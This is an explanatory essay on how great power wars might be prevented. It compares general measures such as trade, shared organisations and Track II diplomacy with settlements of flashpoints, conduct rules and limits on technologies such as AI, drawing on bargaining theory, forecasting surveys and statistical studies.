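# Preventing war between great powers: better general relations, agreements on specific flashpoints, or limits on destabilising technologies such as AI

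## Why great powers fight, and what an agreement can change

A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals. The United States and China qualify today. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, a guide for charitable donors, adds India, because of the size its economy will probably reach, and Russia, because of its nuclear arsenal and its record of using force abroad. World War II killed about 66 million people, and a new war between great powers could be worse. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile from a career advice organisation, puts the chance of some war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. The Founders Pledge report gives about the same chance of a war at least as large as World War II within a century. Both estimates rely heavily on judgement.

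One way to try to lower that risk is a *general intervention*, which aims to improve the whole relationship between rivals through trade, shared institutions, exchanges or declarations of restraint. A well-known example is the Concert of Europe, under which the main European powers consulted one another after the Napoleonic Wars and mostly kept the peace on the continent.

An agreement can also address a single *flashpoint*, a particular place or dispute that could start a war, such as Berlin in 1961 or Taiwan today. A *settlement* decides, divides, neutralises or sets aside the disputed thing itself. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it, but the two countries went to war anyway. A *conduct rule* leaves the dispute unresolved and covers only how forces behave near each other, or how governments communicate in a crisis.

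A *technology agreement* limits the possession, testing, deployment or use of a weapon or military technology. In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii.

Which of these deserves the effort depends on what makes great powers fight in the first place.

### War as a failed bargain

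A conflict of interest does not explain a war by itself. War destroys lives and property whoever wins, so two governments could both do better by agreeing beforehand on something like the expected result. The central question of the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is what stops rational leaders from reaching such an agreement.

A small example shows why a peaceful division that both sides prefer to war should exist. (All numbers in this section are illustrative.) Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side suffers losses worth 0.1. A then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers a peaceful division to war if A gets more than 0.5, and B prefers one if B keeps more than 0.3, which means A gets less than 0.7. Both therefore prefer any division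 that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

This interval is the *bargaining range*. In general it runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of fighting, so its width equals the total cost of the war. Fearon measures those costs relative to the stake, so a state that sees little to gain from winning has high costs even if it expects little damage.

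One possible answer to the puzzle is that some stakes cannot be divided. Fearon accepted this in principle but doubted it in practice, because governments can add money or concessions on other issues, as McKinley had in mind with Cuba. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could have alternated, but convention and domestic politics made the idea unthinkable. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) goes further, arguing that even if A and B cannot split the stake at all, they could draw lots for it. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning, the draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is more than the 0.5 and 0.3 they would get from war. But the loser of the draw can still go to war afterwards. On this view, the underlying problem with an indivisible stake is that nobody can enforce a promise to accept the result.

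A better-supported answer is *private information*. Each government knows things about its forces, plans and willingness to suffer that the other does not, and it can get a better deal by bluffing or hiding them. Suppose A in the example puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A now holds out for at least 0.7, and B will concede at most 0.6. No deal satisfies both, although many would if they had the same facts.

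Russia and Japan judged their chances very differently before they went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance, provided that it attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence, and it knew how much its untested army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia did not believe that Japan would dare to attack and made no real concessions. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct this error just by telling Russia how strong it was. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

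So more talking may help less than one would hope, because states have an incentive to mislead each other. Some wars would probably have happened even with better information. Powell gives the example of 1939. Through the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany while unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, this uncertainty shrank, and Britain became more willing to fight because it now thought he wanted more than it would concede.

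### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

The other main cause is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. This can cause war even when both governments know everything about each other.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1 in each of two periods. A's chance of winning a war is 0.2 today and will be 0.9 tomorrow. The winner of a war today keeps the stakes from both periods, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so B expects 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 from attacking now. If B holds back, the most A can give it today is the whole of the first stake. Tomorrow A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, and no one can enforce a promise by A to take less, so B can count on 0.2 at most. B therefore attacks, because peace is worth no more than 1.2 to it.

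The war is also bad for A, which expects only 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from it. A would rather promise B a total of 1.6 and keep the remaining 0.4. B would accept that division, but it can't trust A to honour the promise.

If an agreement holds A's chance of winning in the second period to 0.5, A can insist on only 0.4 in that period. B can then get up to 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and peace is possible. A has a reason to sign, since 0.4 is better than the 0.3 it expects from war. Fearon likewise concluded from his model that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, because it avoids an attack while it is still weak. He saw the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that had gained territory allowed its rivals to make matching gains, as an example of this.

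Peace is possible under this cap but not guaranteed. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising state offers its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. B would then receive 0.4 tomorrow, for a total of 1.4, and would still prefer to attack. To prevent that, the agreement would have to hold A's later chance of winning to 0.4 or less.

Powell's general condition is that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what it could secure by fighting. In the example, A could secure 0.3 by fighting today and 0.8 by fighting tomorrow, a shift of 0.5. The surplus is only 0.2, which is what the two sides would together lose by fighting. The cap reduces the shift to 0.1, which is less than the surplus.

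Germany in 1914 is the standard example. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power and were willing to run a serious risk of a general war before it grew further. Fearon points out that a declining state, even if it does not expect to be attacked, fears the peace it will have to accept later. Russia might have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but Germany could not have relied on that promise once Russia was stronger. This logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it produced the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

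In the example, A can't bind itself to modest demands, but B has more reason to trust it to keep to the cap, because forces are easier to watch. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that acquiring the weapons for an attack almost always takes a fair amount of time, which gives other states a chance to respond if they can see it happening. B can therefore discover a broken limit while it is still strong enough to act, whereas it would discover a broken promise about demands only when it was too late. The cap's credibility depends on how well B can see what A is building, which is why so much of arms control concerns inspection.

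Weapons can create a commitment problem even without a long-term change in power. If, in the one-period example, whichever side attacks first adds 0.15 to its chance of winning, A expects 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 from a surprise attack, so it wants at least that much from peace. B expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from its own surprise attack, so it will leave A no more than 0.55. No division keeps both of them from attacking. Powell treats this as a form of sudden power shift, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubted that this problem alone has caused many wars. The powers of 1914 had been at peace for years with the same military technology, and they began to worry about the advantage of moving first only late in the crisis. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make every other cause of war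 more dangerous.

Powell also described how the cost of deterrence can lead to war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ready to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but worried that it would cost more than the country could bear, in which case starting a war at a time of its choosing might look better than paying for deterrence indefinitely.

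Both 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge regard periods when one power is catching up with another as especially dangerous, and 80,000 Hours sees a commitment problem at the core of relations between the United States and China. It says a race for advanced AI could make this problem worse, because a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive economic or military lead might want to act before that happened. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to superintelligent AI and also finds commitment problems the more serious of the two.

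### Fear, misreading and accident

The bargaining account applies to leaders who calculate well. Many do not, and even careful leaders have to guess at each other's motives. Jervis gave the classic statement of the *security dilemma*, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before World War I, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Germany built its own fleet, which Britain saw as a threat of invasion.

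Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easier and the difference is plain, states that only want to keep what they have can arm without frightening one another. The bargain of 1922 was meant to create such a situation. Japan's fleet would be too small to beat the American navy except near Japan, and the United States would lack the fortified bases it needed to attack Japan. Jervis conceded that such treaties are rare. Few weapons are useful only for attack, and the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at".

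Fearon argues that the security dilemma explains arms races better than wars, because two frightened states still have every reason to look for a deal that avoids fighting. That seems right but incomplete, since an arms race can produce conditions that he says lead to war, namely fast shifts in power and weapons that reward a first strike. Jervis himself saw a danger in relying too heavily on the security dilemma. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of World War I, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fairer order would satisfy.

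80,000 Hours lists five causes of war, taken from the economist Chris Blattman. Two are uncertainty and commitment problems. A third is *misperception*, in which leaders misjudge a rival's strength, beliefs or resolve without anyone having deceived them. The fourth is that leaders may gain from a war while others suffer the harm. The fifth is rewards such as honour or revenge that offset the harm of war, and these are hard to trade away. 80,000 Hours notes that over Taiwan, the United States has its reputation for defending its friends at stake, and China has its territorial integrity.

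A war could also start by *accident*. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 reconnaissance plane got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He turned back before the fighters met. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation. Still, 80,000 Hours judges that most wars have not begun by accident and that the next one between great powers is more likely to be started deliberately.

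### What each kind of agreement can change

The causes call for different remedies.

| Kind of intervention | Cause of war it mainly addresses | How it could help | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intervention | Misperception and mutual fear | Makes war costlier; makes hostile readings of events less likely | Shifts in power and the reward for striking first |
| Settlement of a flashpoint | A stake that the sides have failed to divide | Fixes who gets what | The temptation to reopen the deal when power shifts |
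| Conduct rule | Accident, and misreading in a crisis | Keeps forces apart; gives leaders time to explain | The dispute itself |
| Technology agreement | Commitment problems and the security dilemma | Slows a shift in power; lowers the reward for striking first; saves money on deterrence | The underlying quarrel, and weapons outside the limits |

The two-period example suggests that general measures can help with commitment problems. Dense trade, for example, might raise the cost of war while A's later chance of winning stays at 0.9. Once war costs each side more than 0.25, up from 0.1, the surplus exceeds the shift in power and peace becomes possible again. A cap on A's strength has the same effect if it brings A's later chance below 0.6. The model gives no reason to prefer either route, so the choice depends on evidence about whether diplomacy can more easily double the cost of a war, or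 slightly more, or limit a rising state's forces enough to cut its later chance of winning by a third.

Another general measure is *Track II* diplomacy, which Founders Pledge recommends. Scientists, businesspeople and other unofficial representatives of two countries meet to discuss shared problems, especially when official channels are strained. These meetings can correct honest mistakes, but they do less to counter deliberate bluffing, because a government that gains by hiding its plans will also hide them from its own unofficial representatives.

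A settlement is directly subject to the commitment problem, because it is a promise about how the stake will be divided in future, which is the promise A could not make believable. It therefore needs support from a stable balance of power or outside guarantors, especially where the disputed place itself confers military strength. The case for technology agreements is strongest when they limit a *destabilising technology*, one that rewards striking first, shortens the time to decide, hides capabilities or shifts power quickly.

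An agreement of any kind has to succeed at four steps before it makes war less likely. If it had a 70 per cent chance of success at each step, it would complete all four only about 24 per cent of the time.

1. **It is reached.** Rivals must find terms that both prefer to having no agreement, and bluffing and mistrust get in the way here just as they do in bargaining over the stake. The purchase of Cuba never got past this point.
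2. **It is kept.** No higher authority punishes a breach. Each party has to see enough of what the other is doing, and soon enough, to make cheating unattractive.
3. **It changes behaviour.** States may sign only what they already intended to do, or move their rivalry to something that the text does not cover. The limits of 1922 left Japan free to build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked until 1930.
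4. **The change lowers the risk of war.** Real restraint can miss the source of danger, or even add to it. Fearon points out that weapons which make total victory or total defeat more likely can discourage war between states that care most about survival, so a ban on them might do harm.

The last step is the hardest to observe. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A treaty can therefore halve the risk of war and still be followed by one, and fifty years of peace can follow a treaty that had no effect.

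## The argument for working on specific risks instead of general tension

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on great power conflict, ranks such a war among the world's most pressing problems. He still advises most readers to work on something narrower, such as preventing a catastrophe involving biotechnology. His main reason is *tractability*, or how much a given amount of effort is likely to reduce a risk.

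### Why general tension looks hard to reduce

Many people already try to prevent war. Clare assumes that about 250,000 US government employees work on related issues and spend 5 per cent of their effort on the problems in his profile, the equivalent of 12,500 people. Think tanks and universities add another 500 on the same assumption. Counting other countries might double or triple the total of 13,000. By comparison, 80,000 Hours had earlier estimated that only about 400 people worked on existential risks from advanced AI. If these rough guesses are right, a newcomer will probably struggle to find an important opportunity that everyone else has missed.

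A newcomer who did gain influence would need to know what to recommend. International relations scholars disagree about when deterrence works, and about whether diplomatic, cultural and economic engagement makes states more peaceful. Little is known about how accurate long-range foreign policy forecasts are, even those by people with excellent records. Advice could also do harm. Clare mentions the argument that larger nuclear arsenals have made major wars less likely but smaller conflicts more likely, because states expect the smaller ones to stay small. Larger arsenals also raise the number of people a war could kill, and he can't tell which effect matters more. He concludes that people in this field can do more by improving decisions case by case than by promoting a fixed set of policies.

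Work on specific risks seems more clearly defined than work on general tension. For example, a great power that is losing a war might release a contagious biological agent. One could try to make the war less likely, or take the level of international tension as given and improve control of such agents. Better control does not reduce the other dangers of war, but Clare thinks it offers more concrete proposals to work on.

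His example of the arsenals is awkward for this argument, because it concerns a specific weapon. A concrete proposal is easier to carry out than a vague one, but its effects may be just as hard to predict. If nobody knows whether larger arsenals make the world safer, nobody knows whether a treaty to shrink them would either. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* also gives arms reductions as an example of a measure whose net effect could be good or bad.

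### The tenfold estimate

Clare identifies five ways in which conflict between great powers could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or lasting damage to humanity's prospects: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. General work to make conflict less likely has the advantage of reducing all five risks at once. But his best guess is that cutting the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than cutting one specific risk by the same amount.

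Suppose that each of the five pathways carries one unit of risk, all of it from conflict. A year's work that cuts one specific risk by 10 per cent removes 0.1 units. A year's work on preventing conflict cuts the chance of conflict by only 1 per cent, but this removes 0.05 units across the five pathways. Work on preventing conflict therefore does half as much good, and someone would have to be twice as effective at it to do as much good as they would by working on a specific risk. Clare advises choosing it only if one would be at least two or three times more effective there.

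The result depends on the multiplier of ten and on the share of each pathway's risk that conflict causes. If these are *m* and *s*, general work has 5*s*/*m* times the benefit of specific work, so it is better when 5*s*/*m* is above 1.

| Share of each risk that comes from conflict | 3 times harder | 10 times harder | 30 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
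| A fifth | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With a multiplier of 10, general work is never the better option in this model, even if conflict causes all of the risk. With a multiplier of 3, it is better only if conflict causes more than 60 per cent of the risk. Clare puts the chance that nuclear weapons directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 0.01 per cent, and guesses that perhaps half of this comes from escalation in a major conflict. If conflict also caused half of the risk from the other pathways, general work would be slightly worse than specific work even with a multiplier of 3.

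The pathways may also contribute different amounts of risk. If conflict causes all of the risk and the multiplier is 10, work on a pathway that makes up 60 per cent of the total does six times as much good as work on conflict. If the pathway makes up 5 per cent, work on conflict does twice as much good as work on the pathway.

The multiplier is not based on any measurement. Clare calls the calculation very rough and says he could easily be wrong. The answer can change at a multiplier somewhere between 3 and 10, well within the range of reasonable guesses.

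### Applying the arithmetic to war itself

Clare compares ways to prevent an existential catastrophe, which is a different aim from preventing war. Stricter control of dangerous pathogens, for example, could prevent a pandemic without changing the chance of war. An agreement that made war over Taiwan less likely would count in his calculation as work on conflict, with benefits along all five pathways. His tenfold estimate is therefore not direct evidence that flashpoint or technology agreements prevent war better than general interventions do.

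He leans towards that view. He thinks some parts of the problem are more neglected and more tractable than great power diplomacy in general. His suggestions include crisis management, the international governance of weapons of mass destruction, and expertise in the riskiest bilateral relationships. The last of these could serve either general or specific work.

A similar calculation can compare work on a flashpoint with work on general relations. Suppose one dispute accounts for 30 per cent of the total chance of war, and a certain effort would cut the danger there by 10 per cent. The total then falls by 3 per cent. If general relations are ten times harder to improve, the same effort spent on them cuts the total by 1 per cent. If they are three times harder, it cuts the total by 3.3 per cent, slightly more than work on the flashpoint would. If general relations are *m* times harder to improve,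 work on the flashpoint reduces the total more whenever the flashpoint's share of the danger is larger than 1/*m*, provided that the rivals do not find something else to fight about.

The danger seems to be spread across several pairs of rivals. Forecasts that 80,000 Hours collected in June 2023 put the chance of war before 2035 at 17 per cent for the United States and China and 19 per cent for China and India. For the United States and Russia, they put it at 20 per cent over the longer period to 2050. If each pair has several disputes, a single dispute could easily account for less than a third of the danger. With a multiplier of 10, that dispute would still be the better target, but with a multiplier of 3 it might not be.

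### Rivalry as a root cause

The main counterargument is that rivalry feeds so many dangers that even slow progress against it is very valuable. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, co-published with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, calls technology competition between great powers a "root driver" of catastrophic risk. In the report's account, governments that compete in this way try to outdo each other militarily, assume the worst about what their rivals are planning, and set up agencies that work in secret. This can lead to war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technologies. Easing the competition might therefore also reduce risks unrelated to war, in which case Clare's calculation would understate the value of easing it.

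Yet the same report names tractability as its biggest concern, because states have strong incentives to compete and people inside them have incentives to encourage the competition. The report also expresses uncertainty about how large the effects of competition are and, in some cases, whether they raise or lower the risk. The remedies it sketches are fairly narrow, such as non-proliferation measures, better threat assessment and research on the culture of safety in government bureaucracies. So someone can believe that rivalry is the root cause and still work on particular parts of it.

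Founders Pledge's earlier report on great power conflict used its own list of five pathways to catastrophe: nuclear war, lasting totalitarian rule, a war that leaves humanity vulnerable to later disasters, a failure to cooperate on global problems, and a technological disaster. The last two could happen without any fighting. Using subjective estimates for each step, the report found that most of the risk came from breakdowns in cooperation and from emerging technologies such as advanced AI.

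The report encouraged donors to fund research and diplomacy on emerging technologies, because philanthropists were giving relatively more to nuclear issues. It also favoured Track II dialogue, which it described as highly neglected. Because many projects in this field could backfire, it looked for those with the least potential for harm. Its advice therefore combined a general measure with work on particular technologies, and it did not estimate how much harder one is than the other.

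### What forecasters expect from particular policies

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected estimates of what some specific policies would achieve. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 5 per cent probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent.

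A second survey, which 109 of the experts and 39 of the superforecasters completed, asked how various policies would change that forecast. Respondents had to count only what the policy itself would cause. For a new treaty between Russia and the United States, for example, they were to count the effect of any limits on weapons but ignore any earlier improvement in relations that the treaty reflected. They also estimated the chance that governments would decide to adopt each policy within three years, both as things stood and if a non-profit team received $500 million to promote it.

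Everyone answered questions about six policies. All figures in the table are medians, and the arrows show the effect of the $500 million.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% → 25% | 10% → 18% |
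| "Failsafe" reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state looks for ways its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% → 30% | 7% → 10% |
| A joint method for assessing AI in nuclear command systems, and a moratorium on high-risk uses, by the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | 20% | 7% | 20% → 30% | 9% → 12% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% → 10% | 5% → 7% |
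| An end to the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike | 10% | 3% | 10% → 20% | 4% → 5% |
| A treaty to stop making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% → 6.5% | 5% → 9% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The table can't show whether specific work is more tractable than general work, because none of its six policies is a general intervention or a settlement. The most popular, the crisis network, is a conduct rule. The AI moratorium, the test ban and the treaty on weapons material are technology agreements, and states could take the other two measures on their own.

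The first survey came a little closer to testing general measures. It asked respondents how their forecast would change if they knew that certain events would happen by 2030. The median respondent would not have changed it for a summit between rivals or an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first. This is weak evidence that such measures do little, because a forecaster who already expected a summit, for example, would have almost no reason to change their forecast on learning that it would happen.

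Some experts were more optimistic about regular talks. Ten of them put the chance of adopting a high-level nuclear dialogue between China and the United States at 45 per cent, and expected it to cut the risk by 25 per cent, as much as the crisis network. But only four superforecasters answered the same questions, and they put the chance of adoption at 13 per cent. Williams and colleagues urge caution with results from such small groups.

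By the experts' median estimates, spending $500 million would raise the chance of a crisis network by 10 percentage points, and the network would cut the risk by a quarter, so the spending would cut the risk by roughly 2.5 per cent in expectation. The same calculation gives 3 per cent for failsafe reviews. The superforecasters' medians give 1.2 per cent for the network and 0.3 per cent for the reviews, so the better choice depends on which group one trusts. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because the survey did not separately consider catastrophes much larger than 10 million deaths, and preventing those may account for much of a policy's value.

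There are other reasons not to treat these numbers as measurements. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, while these forecasts run to 2045. Few of the experts came from East Asia or Eastern Europe. Some respondents seem to have ignored the instruction to count only causal effects, since they gave the treaty on weapons material credit for being a sign that relations among the nuclear powers had improved. And the forecasts cover the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, which a policy could reduce without making war less likely.

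Such a survey is better at showing where informed people agree. Of the experts, 89 per cent thought the crisis network would lower the risk and none thought it would raise it, whereas 8 per cent thought ending the president's sole authority would raise it. The experts agreed much less about how far the network would lower the risk, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 10 to 51 per cent.

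The answers about Taiwan suggest that a flashpoint could matter more than any of the six policies. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade by 2030, and would multiply the forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if it did, raising it from 5 per cent to 11.5 per cent. For the average to remain 5 per cent, the risk without an invasion must be about 2.8 per cent. If the invasion itself caused the extra danger, ruling it out would cut the risk by over 40 per cent.

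But only 36 experts answered the question about the effect of an invasion, and they did not have to say whether an invasion would cause a catastrophe or only be a sign that one was more likely. The result is also hard to reconcile with another answer. The typical expert thought that if a nuclear catastrophe happened, there was only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the rivalry between China and the United States would be its main cause. The two answers can both be right only if a war over Taiwan would often come before a catastrophe caused mainly by another rivalry.

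## Attempts to improve relations in general

The forecasting surveys barely tested general interventions, so evidence on these interventions has to come from diplomatic history and statistical studies of past disputes. Most of the statistical studies are about trade.

### Trade

A government can encourage trade with a rival by cutting tariffs, lifting export bans or supporting its entry into trade organisations. If war would interrupt the trade, both sides have more to lose from fighting, which widens the bargaining range.

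Most tests of this idea use lists of *militarised disputes*, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, studied nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. The baseline pair had a 0.86 per cent chance each year of starting a dispute in which soldiers died. If trade between the two states was important to both economies, the chance fell by about a third, to 0.58 per cent. The chance of a dispute of any kind fell by 20 per cent.

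Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Low or moderate dependence on trade made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely. Trade had no effect on whether a pair of countries went to war, though her data contained only 14 wars. Geography may explain some of the disagreement. Neighbours both trade and fight more than distant countries, so trade can look dangerous when nearness is the real cause. Barbieri controlled for shared borders but, as Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) point out in *Make Trade Not War?*, not for distance.

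Studies can just as easily overstate how much trade promotes peace, because peace also increases trade. Companies avoid markets that a war might close, and governments restrict sales to likely enemies. Oneal and Russett found that a fatal dispute cut trade between the two countries by a third in the following year and by about a quarter the year after. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) likewise finds that both fighting and hostility over trade reduce trade. Because of this *reverse causation*, peaceful pairs of countries would trade more even if trade had never prevented a war.

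Oneal and Russett tried to address this problem by testing whether past trade helps to predict disputes between two countries after accounting for their earlier disputes, and found that it does. But if companies and governments cut trade because they expect a conflict, low trade will predict that conflict without having caused it.

A stronger test needs changes in trade that have nothing to do with relations between the two countries. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the changes caused by the spread of air freight, with data from 1962 to 2014. Cheaper air transport helped trade between some pairs of countries far more than others. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres long and the air route is under 3,000, whereas Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. When trade doubled for this reason,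 the chance of a militarised conflict fell by roughly 30 per cent, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article co-written by one of the researchers for CSIS, a Washington think tank.

*Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) also looked at changes in trade caused by transport costs, and found no detectable effect on how closely two governments aligned politically. Both results could be right if trade gives governments more to lose from fighting without making them agree. But Feng and colleagues also found that trade made governments less likely to see each other as threatening rivals, which suggests that attitudes change too.

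Very few of the pairs in these studies are two great powers, and trade may do less to prevent conflict between great powers. Martin and colleagues, whose data cover 1950 to 2000, found that trade between two countries makes conflict between them less likely, but that their trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them, so it has less reason to make concessions. For pairs less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the growth of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the yearly chance of a conflict from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent. Had trade within each pair stayed at its 1970 level while trade with everyone else grew, the chance would have been 4.81 per cent.

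The effects of both kinds of trade were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, and Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart. Martin and colleagues think this is because faraway countries rarely have disputes that could escalate. The United States and China do have such a dispute, so trade might affect them more than it affects a typical distant pair.

The theory also assumes that war stops trade. But according to an article from the MIT Center for International Studies, the opposing sides in most great power wars since 1854 chose to keep trading with each other. Leaders who expect to keep some of their trade have less to fear from war.

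Trade also affects which side has to concede more. In the one-period example of A and B, the bargaining range for A's share ran from 0.5 to 0.7. If A comes to depend heavily on goods from B, so that war would cost it 0.3 instead of 0.1, the range widens to 0.3 to 0.7. This makes peace easier to reach, but A may have to accept a much smaller share.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) applied this reasoning to the United States and China. In its model, growing trade made a peaceful outcome more likely but weakened America's bargaining position. In the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth 0.2 per cent of US consumption to keep the peace, and by 2015 it no longer had to. Higher American tariffs would win back some bargaining power but raise the risk of war. The model's best US tariff on Chinese goods is 13 per cent if one ignores the risk of war, but 8 per cent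 if one considers that risk and disputes are very likely to end peacefully. It rises to 13 per cent only if the chance of a peaceful outcome falls below 0.6. These figures depend on assumptions about a war that has never happened, but they show why a government might want to loosen ties that help to keep the peace.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect than about current trade. He imagines a country whose economy grows from 100 to 110 through trade. If its partner then cuts it off, output falls to 85, because the country has given up industries it used to have. If it expects to be cut off and lose those 25, war may look better than waiting. His main example is Japan in 1941, which relied on American oil. Japanese leaders thought their economy might eventually recover from the American embargo, but by then the United States and the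 Soviet Union would have overtaken them in regional military power.

Copeland examined 40 periods of great power conflict between 1790 and 1991 and claimed support for his theory in 86.7 per cent of cases. Benjamin Fordham, reviewing Copeland's book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016), objected that every period ended in a crisis or war. The sample leaves out long stretches of calm, such as relations between Britain and the United States after 1896, so it can't show how often trade kept the peace.

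Oneal and Russett tested Copeland's theory on their own data and found no support for it. Pairs of countries whose trade had been falling for seven years were slightly less likely to have a fatal dispute than pairs whose trade had been rising. But past trends are a poor measure of expectations. The embargo that alarmed Japan in 1941, for example, could not have been predicted from any trend. If Copeland is right, a promise of steady access to markets and raw materials could do more for peace than a temporary boom in trade, provided the other side believes it.

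### Shared organisations and unofficial contacts

States can also build ties with rivals by joining the same international organisations. These can mediate disputes, give members better information about one another, and make it easier to trade a concession on one issue for one on another. Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, studied the years 1950 to 1985, when the average pair of states in their data shared 33 memberships. An increase of one standard deviation in shared memberships lowered the yearly chance of a dispute between neighbours from 9.3 to 7.2 per cent.

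The causal evidence is weaker than for trade. Governments often set up organisations with states they already get on with, and only about a tenth of the organisations in this period were open to nearly all states. Russett and colleagues found signs that disputes make states less willing to share memberships. The three statistical methods they used to separate cause from effect gave inconsistent results.

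The thaw between the United States and the People's Republic of China began before they belonged to any of the same organisations. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, secretly visited Beijing in July 1971, three months before China took its seat at the United Nations.

Oneal and Russett's 2001 study found a larger benefit, with shared memberships cutting fatal disputes by 43 per cent, but it also describes a study by Bennett and Stam in which memberships made no significant difference in any of twelve tests. Oneal and Russett think this is partly because the sample included every possible pair of states, most of which have little opportunity to fight. They may be right, but a result that depends so much on the choice of sample is not a firm basis for policy.

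Track II diplomacy is even harder to study statistically, because the meetings are often confidential and nobody has a full list of them. The best-known example is the Pugwash movement, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The meetings have continued since.

Missile defence is one of the stronger cases for the influence of contacts between American and Soviet scientists. In the mid-1960s Soviet leaders saw nothing wrong with defending their cities against missiles. American scientists argued at Pugwash and related meetings that such defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles, and some of their Soviet colleagues took the argument back to Moscow. The Soviet government changed its position and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed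 Forces* (1999), a history of these contacts, gives the scientists part of the credit. But missile defences were expensive and did not work well, so Soviet leaders might have changed their minds anyway.

Evangelista also found that the scientists' influence depended heavily on whether they could reach top leaders and whether those leaders wanted to listen. Other efforts failed. In 1967, for example, Kissinger, then a professor, passed an American proposal to North Vietnam with the help of a French scientist he knew through Pugwash, but no peace talks followed.

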